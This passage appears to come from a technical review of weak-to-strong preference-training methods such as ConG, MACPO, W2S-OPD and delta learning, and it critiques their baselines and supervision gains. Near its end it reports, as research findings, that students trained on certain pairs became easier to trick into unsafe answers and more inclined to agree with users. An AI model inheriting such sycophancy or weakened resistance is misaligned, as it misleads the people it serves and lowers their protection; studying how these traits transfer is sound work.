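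*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), which introduces the ConG method, raises the same issue. Its weak models have 3 billion parameters and its students have 7 or 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers used to train the weak models, so their training depended on a model at least roughly as large as the students.

### Better training answers from the weak model

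ConG uses the weak model's change to write answers. The technique behind it, contrastive decoding, compares two models at every token and prefers tokens that one of them likes more than the other does. In ConG these are the weak model's checkpoints after and before DPO. Each candidate token gets the score

$$\log\pi_{\text{after}}-(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{before}}$$

and the model writes the token with the highest score. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the likeliest one are eligible, which keeps out very unlikely words. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary decoding from the trained model. The experiments used 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama.

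Suppose one token has a probability of 40% both before and after DPO, while DPO raises another token's probability from 10% to 30%. Ordinary decoding picks the first token, but contrastive decoding with $\alpha=0.5$ picks the second, because it scores about −0.05 and the first scores about −0.46.

The strong student first goes through SFT on the answers written this way. It then writes its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the weak model's answer. No judge checks whether the weak model's answer is better. The justification is that contrastive decoding produces answers with a high implicit reward. The proof of this mistakenly replaces $\pi_{\text{after}}^{\alpha}$ with $\pi_{\text{after}}$, so the result doesn't follow for the formula the method uses. The measurements support the claim better. The implicit reward fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose toward ordinary decoding,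 and answers written at $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less won more comparisons.

The next table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, then Arena-Hard win rates. The weak models are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the strong models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Model and training | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, start | 13.8 / 33.8 | 20.2 / 20.2 |
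| Weak model, DPO | 29.4 / 44.3 | 31.4 / 29.3 |
| Weak model, ConG on itself | 35.9 / 53.5 | 34.7 / 32.6 |
| Strong model, start | 32.3 / 40.1 | 28.1 / 25.2 |
| Strong model, SFT on the DPO-trained weak model's ordinary answers | 33.0 / 40.7 | 28.7 / 25.9 |
| Strong model, Tao and Li's method | 36.8 / 52.0 | 30.8 / 34.0 |
| Strong model, first stage of ConG | 38.7 / 57.8 | 33.7 / 39.2 |
| Strong model, full ConG | 43.0 / 61.2 | 38.3 / 43.3 |

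ConG makes much better use of the weak model than ordinary imitation does, and it clearly beats Tao and Li's method. But after DPO the "weak" models are no longer clearly weaker. The Llama supervisor outscores its student's starting point on both benchmarks, and the Qwen supervisor does so on Arena-Hard. The table has no row for a strong model trained with DPO on its own answers using the same 8B reward model, which would give it a similar chance to improve. The team ran DPO and other preference methods only on the weak models. For the strong ones, they write, "supervision signals must come from the weak model for fairness". That is a fair way to compare weak-to-strong methods with each other, but it excludes the comparison that would measure the gain from weak supervision.

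A secondary experiment comes closer to a comparison with a strong model that improves itself. The team varied the sizes of the two Qwen models to study the capability gap between supervisor and student, including a run in which both were 7B. If the same model played both roles, this is ConG with no weak supervisor, since the strong model's own change in training guides the responses it writes. The 7B student improved significantly more with the 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one, so the supervision gain from the 1.5B model would be negative. The values appear only in a chart, and the appendix adds no self-alignment results for the strong models. The team presents the result as evidence that small capability gaps help weak-to-strong training, but the result also suggests that a much weaker supervisor is of little use when there is enough compute to preference-train the strong model itself.

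The choice of weak model made little difference. When the team swapped supervisors between the families, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4% on Arena-Hard with the Llama supervisor and 61.2% with the Qwen supervisor, although the Llama supervisor itself had scored 15 points below the Qwen one after DPO. Llama 3 8B did about as well with either supervisor (44.7% and 43.3%). Both supervisors may be passing on the same thing, such as the preferences of the reward model that ranked their training answers.

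When the team reran WSPO as a baseline, both students ended well below their starting points on Arena-Hard, at 33.7% for Qwen and 16.9% for Llama. The team had expected lower scores because they replaced the UltraFeedback responses with ones written by the weak model, to keep outside text out of the comparison, so the drop is not a failed replication. It does suggest that WSPO depends heavily on the text used to train the student to copy the weak model's change.

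### Guiding the strong model while it writes

The weak model's change can also guide a strong model without further training. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the strong model write several continuations of about 30 tokens each. It scores each partial answer by the log-ratio of the probabilities assigned by two small models, one from after preference training and one from before. The search keeps the few highest-scoring answers, has the strong model continue them, and repeats this until the answers are complete. Because scoring requires only the strong model's text, the method works even for a strong model available only through an API.

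If the pieces are as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-n scored by the weak log-ratio. This is the main baseline, and it uses the same number of samples as the method, which is 16 for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two pairs of small 7B models, Zephyr and Tulu.

| Strong model | Unaided | Zephyr: best-of-n / search | Tulu: best-of-n / search |
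|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 / 13.7 | 11.6 / 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 / 19.1 | 16.7 / 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 / 27.2 | 22.4 / 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 / 37.9 | 36.0 / 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 / 20.1 | 18.6 / 19.8 |

Averaged over the ten combinations, search adds 3.6 points and best-of-n adds 1.8, so choosing among whole answers accounts for about half of the gain. Both methods use the weak models, so the comparison shows only that selecting earlier and more often helps.

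To test the strong model alone, Zhou and colleagues ran beam search, which keeps the partial answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. The four Llama models' scores changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. This is a weak baseline, because a probable answer needn't be a good one. Zhou and colleagues could also have had the strong model judge its own samples, as in the best-of-n baseline described earlier, or used its own log-ratio as the reward. They used the untuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in other experiments, but didn't pair them with the tuned versions to guide the search.

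They did compare search with direct training of the strong model on a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts, where a reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. Search guided by GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored nearly as well as fine-tuning the large models directly. The supervision gain against that baseline was therefore slightly negative, but search avoided the need to train the large models. It requires more computation at answering time, since each answer takes up to 16 samples and repeated scoring by two small models.

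Emulated fine-tuning adds the same weak log-ratio to the strong model's log-probabilities at every token. This samples directly from the kind of distribution that WSPO trains toward. The weak and strong models must share a vocabulary, so on AlpacaEval 2.0 Zhou and colleagues could test the method only on the two Llama 2 models. Even at the best setting they tried, the results ranged from 1.0 points below the unaided model to 0.4 points above it.

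### A token-by-token teacher for math and code

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, turn that combined distribution into a teacher. Their method, W2S-OPD, has the student write its own answers. At each token, it trains the student toward

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\pi_{+}}{\pi_{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the student, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the better and worse of two weak models. This is WSPO's target with $\alpha=1/\gamma$, but it applies to one token at a time. The probabilities of all possible next tokens are easy to add up, so the normalizer that WSPO leaves out is no problem here.

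The tasks are competition math and programming, where a program can check the answer, so the results apply to preference training only by analogy. The student is Qwen3-8B. In the main experiment, the two weak models are Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on checked answers. Another version compares a 4B model with a 0.6B model, and a third compares a 4B model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong one.

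| Model | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B student, start | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Student trained directly toward the 4B expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD, change from reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B model against 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD, correct against wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

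The 34.8-point gain on math is the largest in this section, and the 8B student ends up 3 points above its 4B teacher. But the teacher was much better at math than the student when training began. The obvious strong-only baseline is to run the teacher's reinforcement learning directly on the 8B model, which Yu and colleagues did not do. Their method is meant to avoid that computation, and the student needed only 100 training steps, after 500 for the teacher. Without the baseline, it is unknown how much weak supervision added on math, so the results support a claim about saving compute better than one about what weak supervision can add.

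Yu and colleagues got these gains without amplifying the weak model's change, using $\alpha=1$ for math and 0.75 for code. Higher values eventually hurt performance on most benchmarks. WSPO's $\gamma=0.1$, by contrast, corresponds to $\alpha=10$. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning had already changed the 4B model a lot, whereas DPO had barely improved the small models in WSPO.

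The comparison of the 4B and 0.6B models is closer to real weak supervision, because both are worse than the student and neither received extra training. The student still gained 6.0 points on math and 1.2 on code. A lower sampling temperature might provide some of this gain, because all of the tests sampled at a temperature of 1, and Zhao and colleagues found that training can make base models less sensitive to temperature. The reported experiments don't include a test of this. They also don't include a simple control for the hints, in which the 8B model reads the correct and wrong hints itself.

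*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three methods, including W2S-OPD, that were developed independently at about the same time and use the difference between two teacher checkpoints. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives two of them the same weak teacher so that they can be compared fairly. It also adapts OPSD, in which a model learns from its own correct solutions, by replacing these with the weak teacher's correct solutions where they exist. Running the original OPSD on the same problems would provide a strong-only baseline.

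## Weak models that write the training responses

Training a stronger model to imitate a weak model's responses tends to lower its performance, so the more successful methods train it on the contrast between a better response and a worse one. One of these methods, MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization), can be compared with a self-rewarding baseline.

### How MACPO builds its pairs

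*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used three small teachers (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a much larger student, Llama 2 70B. All four were base models. The data came from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response comparisons with safety labels. Each dataset supplied 10,000 training examples. The teachers trained on gold answers for half of the examples, and the student received only the questions from the other half.

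1. Each teacher goes through SFT on the good answers in the gold half. The student then goes through SFT on answers that one of the teachers writes to the other questions.
2. A second copy of each teacher trains on bad answers from the gold half. A second copy of the student trains on the bad answers that one of these teacher copies writes. The copies only write rejected responses, and they don't change after this step.
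3. All three teachers answer each question. The answer that the student finds least surprising, measured by its perplexity, becomes the chosen response. The student's badly behaved copy writes the rejected one.
4. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a small extra term for imitating the chosen response.
5. The teachers train in the same way, with the student's new answers as the chosen responses and their own bad copies' answers as the rejected ones. They then write the chosen responses for the next round.

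Lyu and colleagues argue that examples of good behavior should come from other models, because a model trained repeatedly on its own good answers collapses. They think the model should supply its own examples of bad behavior, since these show the mistakes it is likely to make.

### Comparison with the strong-only baselines

An outside reward model scored the trained students' answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the self-rewarding round with the highest average score and the first round of each of the other baselines.

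| Training of Llama 2 70B | Average | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF helpful | HH-RLHF harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on weak answers | 49.41 | 51.44 | 38.30 | 58.49 |
| SPIN | 51.62 | 55.52 | 40.71 | 58.63 |
| RLAIF | 53.61 | 59.21 | 45.26 | 56.37 |
| RLCD | 55.26 | 53.77 | 52.77 | 59.23 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 56.57 | 60.14 | 51.79 | 57.77 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 59.47 | 61.16 | 58.06 | 59.20 |
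| MACPO, round 3 | 67.85 | 63.49 | 69.81 | 70.25 |

MACPO gained 18.44 points over SFT on weak answers. Self-rewarding gained 7.16 points over the same baseline, or 39% as much, so weak supervision accounts for at most 11.28 points of MACPO's gain. After one round of each method, MACPO led self-rewarding by only 4.51 points. Most of its final lead came in the second round, when MACPO rose by 7.88 points and self-rewarding by 1.61.

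The results behind this average vary widely between datasets. Self-rewarding achieved 72% of MACPO's gain on PKU-SafeRLHF and 43% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it scored slightly below SFT on weak answers, while MACPO gained almost 12 points.

Lyu and colleagues group the baselines in a way that obscures which ones use a weak model. They list RLCD among methods in which a strong teacher trains a weaker student, but in their version the untuned 70B model writes both responses in each pair, one under a prompt asking for good behavior and the other under a prompt asking for bad behavior. Because the weak teachers contribute nothing to these pairs, RLCD is close to a strong-only baseline. The paper doesn't state which checkpoint DPO started from, and if it was the one fine-tuned on weak answers, some weak supervision remains. SPIN is listed under self-alignment, but here its chosen responses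 come from a weak teacher and only the rejected ones come from the student.

In both RLAIF and self-rewarding, the 70B model writes two answers per question. A 7B teacher scores them in RLAIF, while the 70B model scores them itself in self-rewarding. After one round, RLAIF averaged 53.61 and self-rewarding averaged 54.96, so using the weak judge instead of the strong one lowered the score by 1.35 points. Neither model was specifically trained to judge. If the two runs are otherwise alike, MACPO's advantage probably doesn't come from small models being better judges.

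GPT-4o and human raters also compared MACPO's answers with the baselines' on 100 prompts from each dataset. The entries below are MACPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent and judge | HH-RLHF helpful | HH-RLHF harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, GPT-4o | 77–10 | 72–12 | 44–18 |
| Self-rewarding, humans | 80–11 | 66–19 | 56–16 |
| RLCD, GPT-4o | 69–15 | 66–22 | 67–8 |
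| RLCD, humans | 74–12 | 50–23 | 80–5 |

MACPO beats both baselines in human ratings as well as reward-model scores, by margins too wide to be chance. However, its advantage over RLCD nearly disappears on MT-Bench. Students trained on helpfulness data scored 2.11 there after SFT on weak answers, 3.69 after self-rewarding, 4.59 after RLCD and 4.63 after MACPO, so RLCD achieved 98% of MACPO's gain over SFT. MT-Bench covers subjects such as math, coding and writing, which differ from the conversations in HH-RLHF. The weak teachers may have helped the student mainly with the kind of conversation they had trained on.

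### How fair the comparison is

The self-rewarding baseline had only two candidate answers per question, half as many as Yuan and colleagues used, which gave DPO less contrast to learn from. The judge was also poorly prepared. Lyu and colleagues describe it as the "initialized" strong student, which could mean either the base model or the version fine-tuned on weak answers. They don't mention training it on examples of judging, which Yuan and colleagues had to do with their judge.

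MACPO also used more gold data. Its teachers learned from gold examples of good behavior, and the bad copies of those teachers learned from gold examples of bad behavior. The strong model could have learned from both directly. One baseline would train Llama 2 70B with SFT and DPO on the gold half. Another would fine-tune one copy on the good answers and one on the bad answers, then use the two copies to write new pairs. Lyu and colleagues report neither, so the 11.28 points include any benefit the strong model could have gotten from the gold data without teachers.

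The teachers were not clearly weaker than the student, either. On 100 helpfulness questions, the student's own answers averaged a reward of 37.96, while the three teachers' answers averaged between 42.31 and 42.94. This may be because the teachers had learned from gold answers, while the student had learned only from a teacher's imitations of them. Llama 3 8B is also a newer model, and its Instruct version outscored Llama 2 70B Chat in Zhou and colleagues' tests. So in the first round, MACPO trained the student toward answers better than its own, which is easier than learning from worse ones.

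The starting point may make all of the gains look larger than they are. SFT on weak answers could have left the 70B model worse than it was with a good prompt, and the results don't include the prompted base model. That model generated RLCD's pairs, so it could evidently write usable answers when prompted.

### Which parts of MACPO matter

The ablation closest to self-improvement replaces the teachers' chosen responses with the student's own. Students trained this way did worse than those trained with full MACPO, and their scores, shown only in a chart, fell from the second round on. This is decent evidence that the teachers' text helps, especially in later rounds. But in the full method, the student chooses among three teachers' answers, and the description of the ablation mentions no selection among several of the student's own. A fairer version would draw three answers from the student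 and keep the best one. The ablation also still depends on a weak model, because the rejected responses came from the copy trained on a weak model's bad answers.

Almost all of MACPO's first-round lead over self-rewarding and RLCD depended on the strong model's choice among the three weak teachers' answers. When Lyu and colleagues picked one of those answers at random instead, the average after one round fell from 59.47 to 55.35, about the same as one round of self-rewarding (54.96) or RLCD (55.26). After three rounds, random selection reached 64.50, still well above both baselines.

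With one teacher, the student got worse after the second round on every dataset, while with three teachers it kept improving through the third round. Freezing the teachers after their initial training also lowered the student's scores. In the full method, the teachers learn from the student, so part of what they later teach it comes from the student.

Finally, the rejected responses worked much better when the student's own bad copy wrote them than when the weak teachers' bad copies did. The 70B student therefore supplies the rejected response in every pair and chooses the preferred one. MACPO's result comes from the weak and strong models working together, and the 11.28-point supervision gain measures how much the whole arrangement improves on a rather poorly equipped version of self-rewarding.

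### Pairs from two small models

In MACPO, the chosen responses were better than the student's own, at least at first. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student can improve even when the chosen responses are no better than its own, as long as each is better than the rejected response it is paired with. They call this difference in quality the delta.

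In their recipe, a small model and a still smaller one from the same family both answer each prompt. The larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and no judge checks it. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint of the open model Tülu 3 from just before preference training. They compared their data with Tülu 3's own preference data, which uses responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

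| Model or training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, start | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B itself | 57.5 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| DPO, Tülu 3's preference data | 63.0 |

The best small-model pair matched the much more expensive data. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because its score of 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds. The same pair also matched the original preference data when training another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8).

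The "weak" model was much stronger than the student at some skills, which can't be seen from the averages. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1%, while the student scored 31.2% before training and 42.6% after. Cases where the small model was worse are more informative. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2% on GSM8K, almost 10 points below the student, yet training the student to prefer its answers to the 0.5B model's raised the student's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

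Simply imitating weak answers lowered benchmark scores instead. In a preliminary experiment, the team removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar gains. It trained Qwen3-8B with DPO separately on pairs from three families of small models, then merged the small sets of weight changes from each run. The merged model scored 6.8 points higher than the original Qwen3-8B on reasoning tests, compared with a gain of 4.7 from the best single family. All of the small models scored below Qwen3-8B. The baselines were the original Qwen3-8B and other ways of using the same weak pairs, so they don't show how much Qwen3-8B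 could have improved without the small models. The questions came from GSM8K's training set, which has an answer key, so a strong-only baseline could have trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct and incorrect solutions.

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses size-labeled pairs in a full training recipe for an open model. Combining them with GPT-judged pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

### Why two poor responses can teach a better student

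SFT trains the student to imitate a response, which makes the student worse if the response is worse than what it already writes. DPO instead raises the probability of one response relative to another. Faults that both responses share have little influence, because the loss pushes toward them in one response and away from them in the other. The student therefore learns mostly from what makes one response better than the other, and it can still improve this way when it already writes better than both.

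Geng and colleagues show this with a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

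The reversed pairs and the pairs with no difference show that the direction of the preference caused the increase. The 81.1 also shows that the pairs set no limit on the increase, since the student turned nearly every word into a heading after training.

They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, in which a model with parameters $\theta$ answers a yes-or-no question $x$ by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that answer every question correctly. The teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ give the chosen and rejected answers. When the teachers agree, the two answers are the same and the pair has no effect. Averaged over all questions, with the teachers' parameters scaled to length 1, a training step moves the student in the direction

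$$\theta_c-\theta_r$$

Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student with $\theta^*$. A higher value means higher accuracy. The part of the step that points toward $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however bad both are. The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. Training initially helps the student if

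$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\big\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\big\rangle$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the student's and teachers' parameters at right angles to $\theta^*$, that is, their errors. The right-hand side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own error. With thousands of parameters, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so this term is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and randomly drawn teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

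The proof guarantees some improvement, but it can be tiny. If the teachers' errors in this example are completely unrelated, the student peaks at about 80.2%. Training for much longer makes it copy those errors, and its accuracy falls toward 57%. If the teachers make the same kind of error and the weaker one makes more of it, most of the error cancels and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason to take both models from the same family, though real language models are far more complicated than this example.

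### What this means for label quality

In the logistic model, individual labels can be wrong as long as the chosen answers are better on average. Suppose the larger teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the smaller one on 60%, with independent errors. They disagree on 46% of questions, and the larger one is right on 61% of those. Preferring its answer gives the wrong label on the other 39%, which weakens the useful signal but doesn't reverse it.

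Reversing a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average training step by $1-2\varepsilon$. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' best pairs. If the other 19.5% were random mistakes, the average step would be 61% of its full size. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size-based labels. Tao and Li reversed 39.4% of the labels at random in their experiment, which would reduce the average step to 21% of its full size and fits the clear drop in their student's score.

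The size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses also matters. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student's own, and hardly at all beyond that. Two pairings made the student worse, both with the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones and a 32B or 14B model's answers as the rejected ones. Perhaps DPO taught the student to avoid responses that were much better than its own.

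Results on reasoning tasks are less clear. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of math solutions written by the smaller Nemotron-4B. They tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect final answers for the preferred and rejected solutions. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on math. It reached 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to incorrect ones and 71.9% when both were incorrect. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones gave a score between 71.9% and 73.0%.

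Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But both solutions in each pair came from the same model, so there was no built-in reason to expect an incorrect chosen solution to be better than an incorrect rejected one. A general effect of the training, for example on answer format, would also explain the smaller gains. Geng and colleagues found that training on reversed pairs made the student worse, so this effect, if it exists, does not occur in every setting.

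### Other traits that come with the difference

Model size is correlated with quality, but also with length, formatting and other habits. If the larger model always writes the chosen response, DPO has no signal that separates quality from these other differences.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single irrelevant trait predicts which response is chosen. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that have the trait. The best guess based on the trait alone is right with probability

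$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the chosen response can be identified from bullet points alone 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. In tests on math answers, formatting alone was enough to tell one pair of models apart almost perfectly.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts of an existing preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with size-labeled pairs. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's scores on four benchmarks by an average of 4.80 points, while the size-labeled pairs lowered them by an average of 0.14. Students learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with the size-labeled pairs, but they didn't get better at the tasks.

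This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success on a larger OLMo 2 model, and response length might explain part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues' chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and their rejected ones 777, whereas Curci and colleagues' larger Qwen3 models wrote the longer response about 82% of the time. But paired responses from two OLMo 2 models were almost the same length and still gave poor results, so length can't be the whole explanation.

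Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge for individual pairs, improved the average result for three of four students, but it remained well below the result with the original data. MACPO's rejected responses always come from a badly trained copy of the student, so it has the same risk of teaching irrelevant habits. MACPO kept improving for longer with three teachers, which fits the idea that using a variety of models to write the responses helps.

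Some of the inherited traits are harmful. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the student trained to prefer the 3B model's responses became easier to trick too. The student's average score on three tests of resistance to these attacks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data lowered the score to 79.1, so the prompts probably account for much of the drop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training a student to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's made it more inclined to agree with users, and that reversing the preference removed the effect.

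### Pairs that use the student's own responses

Geng and colleagues' comparison with Tülu 3 shows that cheap outside responses can replace expensive ones. Measuring the supervision gain requires a run in which the student writes the responses itself, and one of their control experiments comes close to this. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's.

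| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |
| DPO on the filtered UltraFeedback pairs | 64.5 |

Here the weak model supplies only the rejected responses, and the student still gains 0.4 points. The last row, from the preliminary experiment, uses weaker models' responses as both chosen and rejected and gains 0.6. On this student, weak chosen responses were therefore worth at most 0.2 points more than the student's own. That difference may have nothing to do with which model wrote the responses, because the two runs used different prompts and the UltraFeedback responses were ranked using GPT-4's ratings. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also had less room to improve than Tülu-3-8B-SFT because it had already been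 through preference training.

Lee and colleagues' experiments include a similar run. The rejected solutions always came from a 3B model, while the chosen ones came from various models, including the student, Nemotron-8B. A judge rated how well each solution's steps followed from one another, on a scale of 1 to 5. The gap between the student's ratings and the 3B model's was 2.01 points, compared with 0.96 for a weaker 7B model. Math scores hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions, but science and code scores rose with this gap. The student's own solutions should therefore work at least as well as the 7B model's, although the individual results appear only in a chart.

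Both of these runs still take their rejected responses from a weaker model. RLCD shows how to replace that model by prompting a strong model to write deliberately bad answers. Geng and colleagues report no run that does this for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so it is unknown how much of its 6.2-point gain required the two small models.

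## Tuning, starting checkpoints and repeated runs

Many of the leads in the previous sections are over a strong model trained with DPO or a related method. If the researchers chose poor settings for that baseline, better settings would have narrowed the lead. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how large this effect can be by training Qwen3 models of five sizes at many settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was only 176 points, and the worst settings ended below that checkpoint, so a new method could beat DPO at one of those settings without improving on the checkpoint.

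### What the settings do

For one preference pair, DPO moves the student's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad m=\hat r_w-\hat r_l$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. At a higher $\beta$, the pair's effect on the student fades after a smaller change in the odds, which keeps the student closer to the reference model.

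The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the number of updates is the number of pairs times the number of epochs (passes through the data), divided by the batch size. Together they limit how much training can change the student. With a low learning rate and a short run, training may end long before $\beta$ makes any difference. With a high learning rate, the updates can damage the model before the gradient shrinks, and raising $\beta$ may limit the damage without producing a good model. A sweep over $\beta$ at one learning rate can therefore miss every good setting.

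Extra epochs repeat the same pairs, so the gap $m$ can keep growing on pairs the student has memorized while its answers stay the same or get worse. Zhu and colleagues saw something like this at $\beta=2$, where the reward on the training data rose to about 1 but the benchmark score didn't improve.

Loss on held-out pairs can be a poor guide for choosing the settings and the stopping point. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest loss, its chat score was on average closer to the worst setting's than to the best's, and for the 0.6-billion-parameter model it was the worst setting. The best setting also depends on what the researchers want to improve. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ gave the best results on chat benchmarks, while a rate five times as high was best on tests such as math and multiple-choice questions.

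### The DPO sweep in the WSPO experiments

Zhu and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$ when they trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO. The untrained model had an Arena-Hard win rate of 39.7%.

| $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after DPO | 35.7 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 37.9 |

They suggest that the model had already trained on this preference data, or that DPO interfered with its developers' more careful preference training. Either is plausible, but the training settings may also be at fault. They used a batch size of 32 for three epochs and don't state a learning rate. The scores are lowest where $\beta$ lets the student move furthest, and return to about the untrained score at higher values. Too high a learning rate or too many updates would probably produce roughly this pattern.

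Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs. A batch size of 128 and one epoch generally worked best for all the methods they compared. On Zhu and colleagues' 64,000 pairs, those settings would give 500 updates instead of 6,000. Meng and colleagues also searched four learning rates for each method, because the best rate differed between methods and the choice had a large effect on the scores. They warn that earlier researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak.

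In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.3% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard. That 10.3-point gain happens to equal WSPO's lead over DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but it doesn't show that better tuning would have closed the gap. Meng and colleagues used a different model and judge, and they trained on the model's own answers, ranked by a separate reward model, whereas Zhu and colleagues used ready-made responses. Still, the Llama result shows that a finished chat model can gain a lot from DPO, so the flat scores in the table are only weak evidence that Qwen2-7B-Instruct couldn't.

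WSPO did well with the same batch size and number of epochs as DPO, but matching these settings doesn't make the comparison equal, because a schedule that suits one loss may be too long for the other. WSPO's loss gives the student a fixed target, so extra updates mostly bring it closer to that target. DPO's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so extra updates can keep moving the student away from its starting point.

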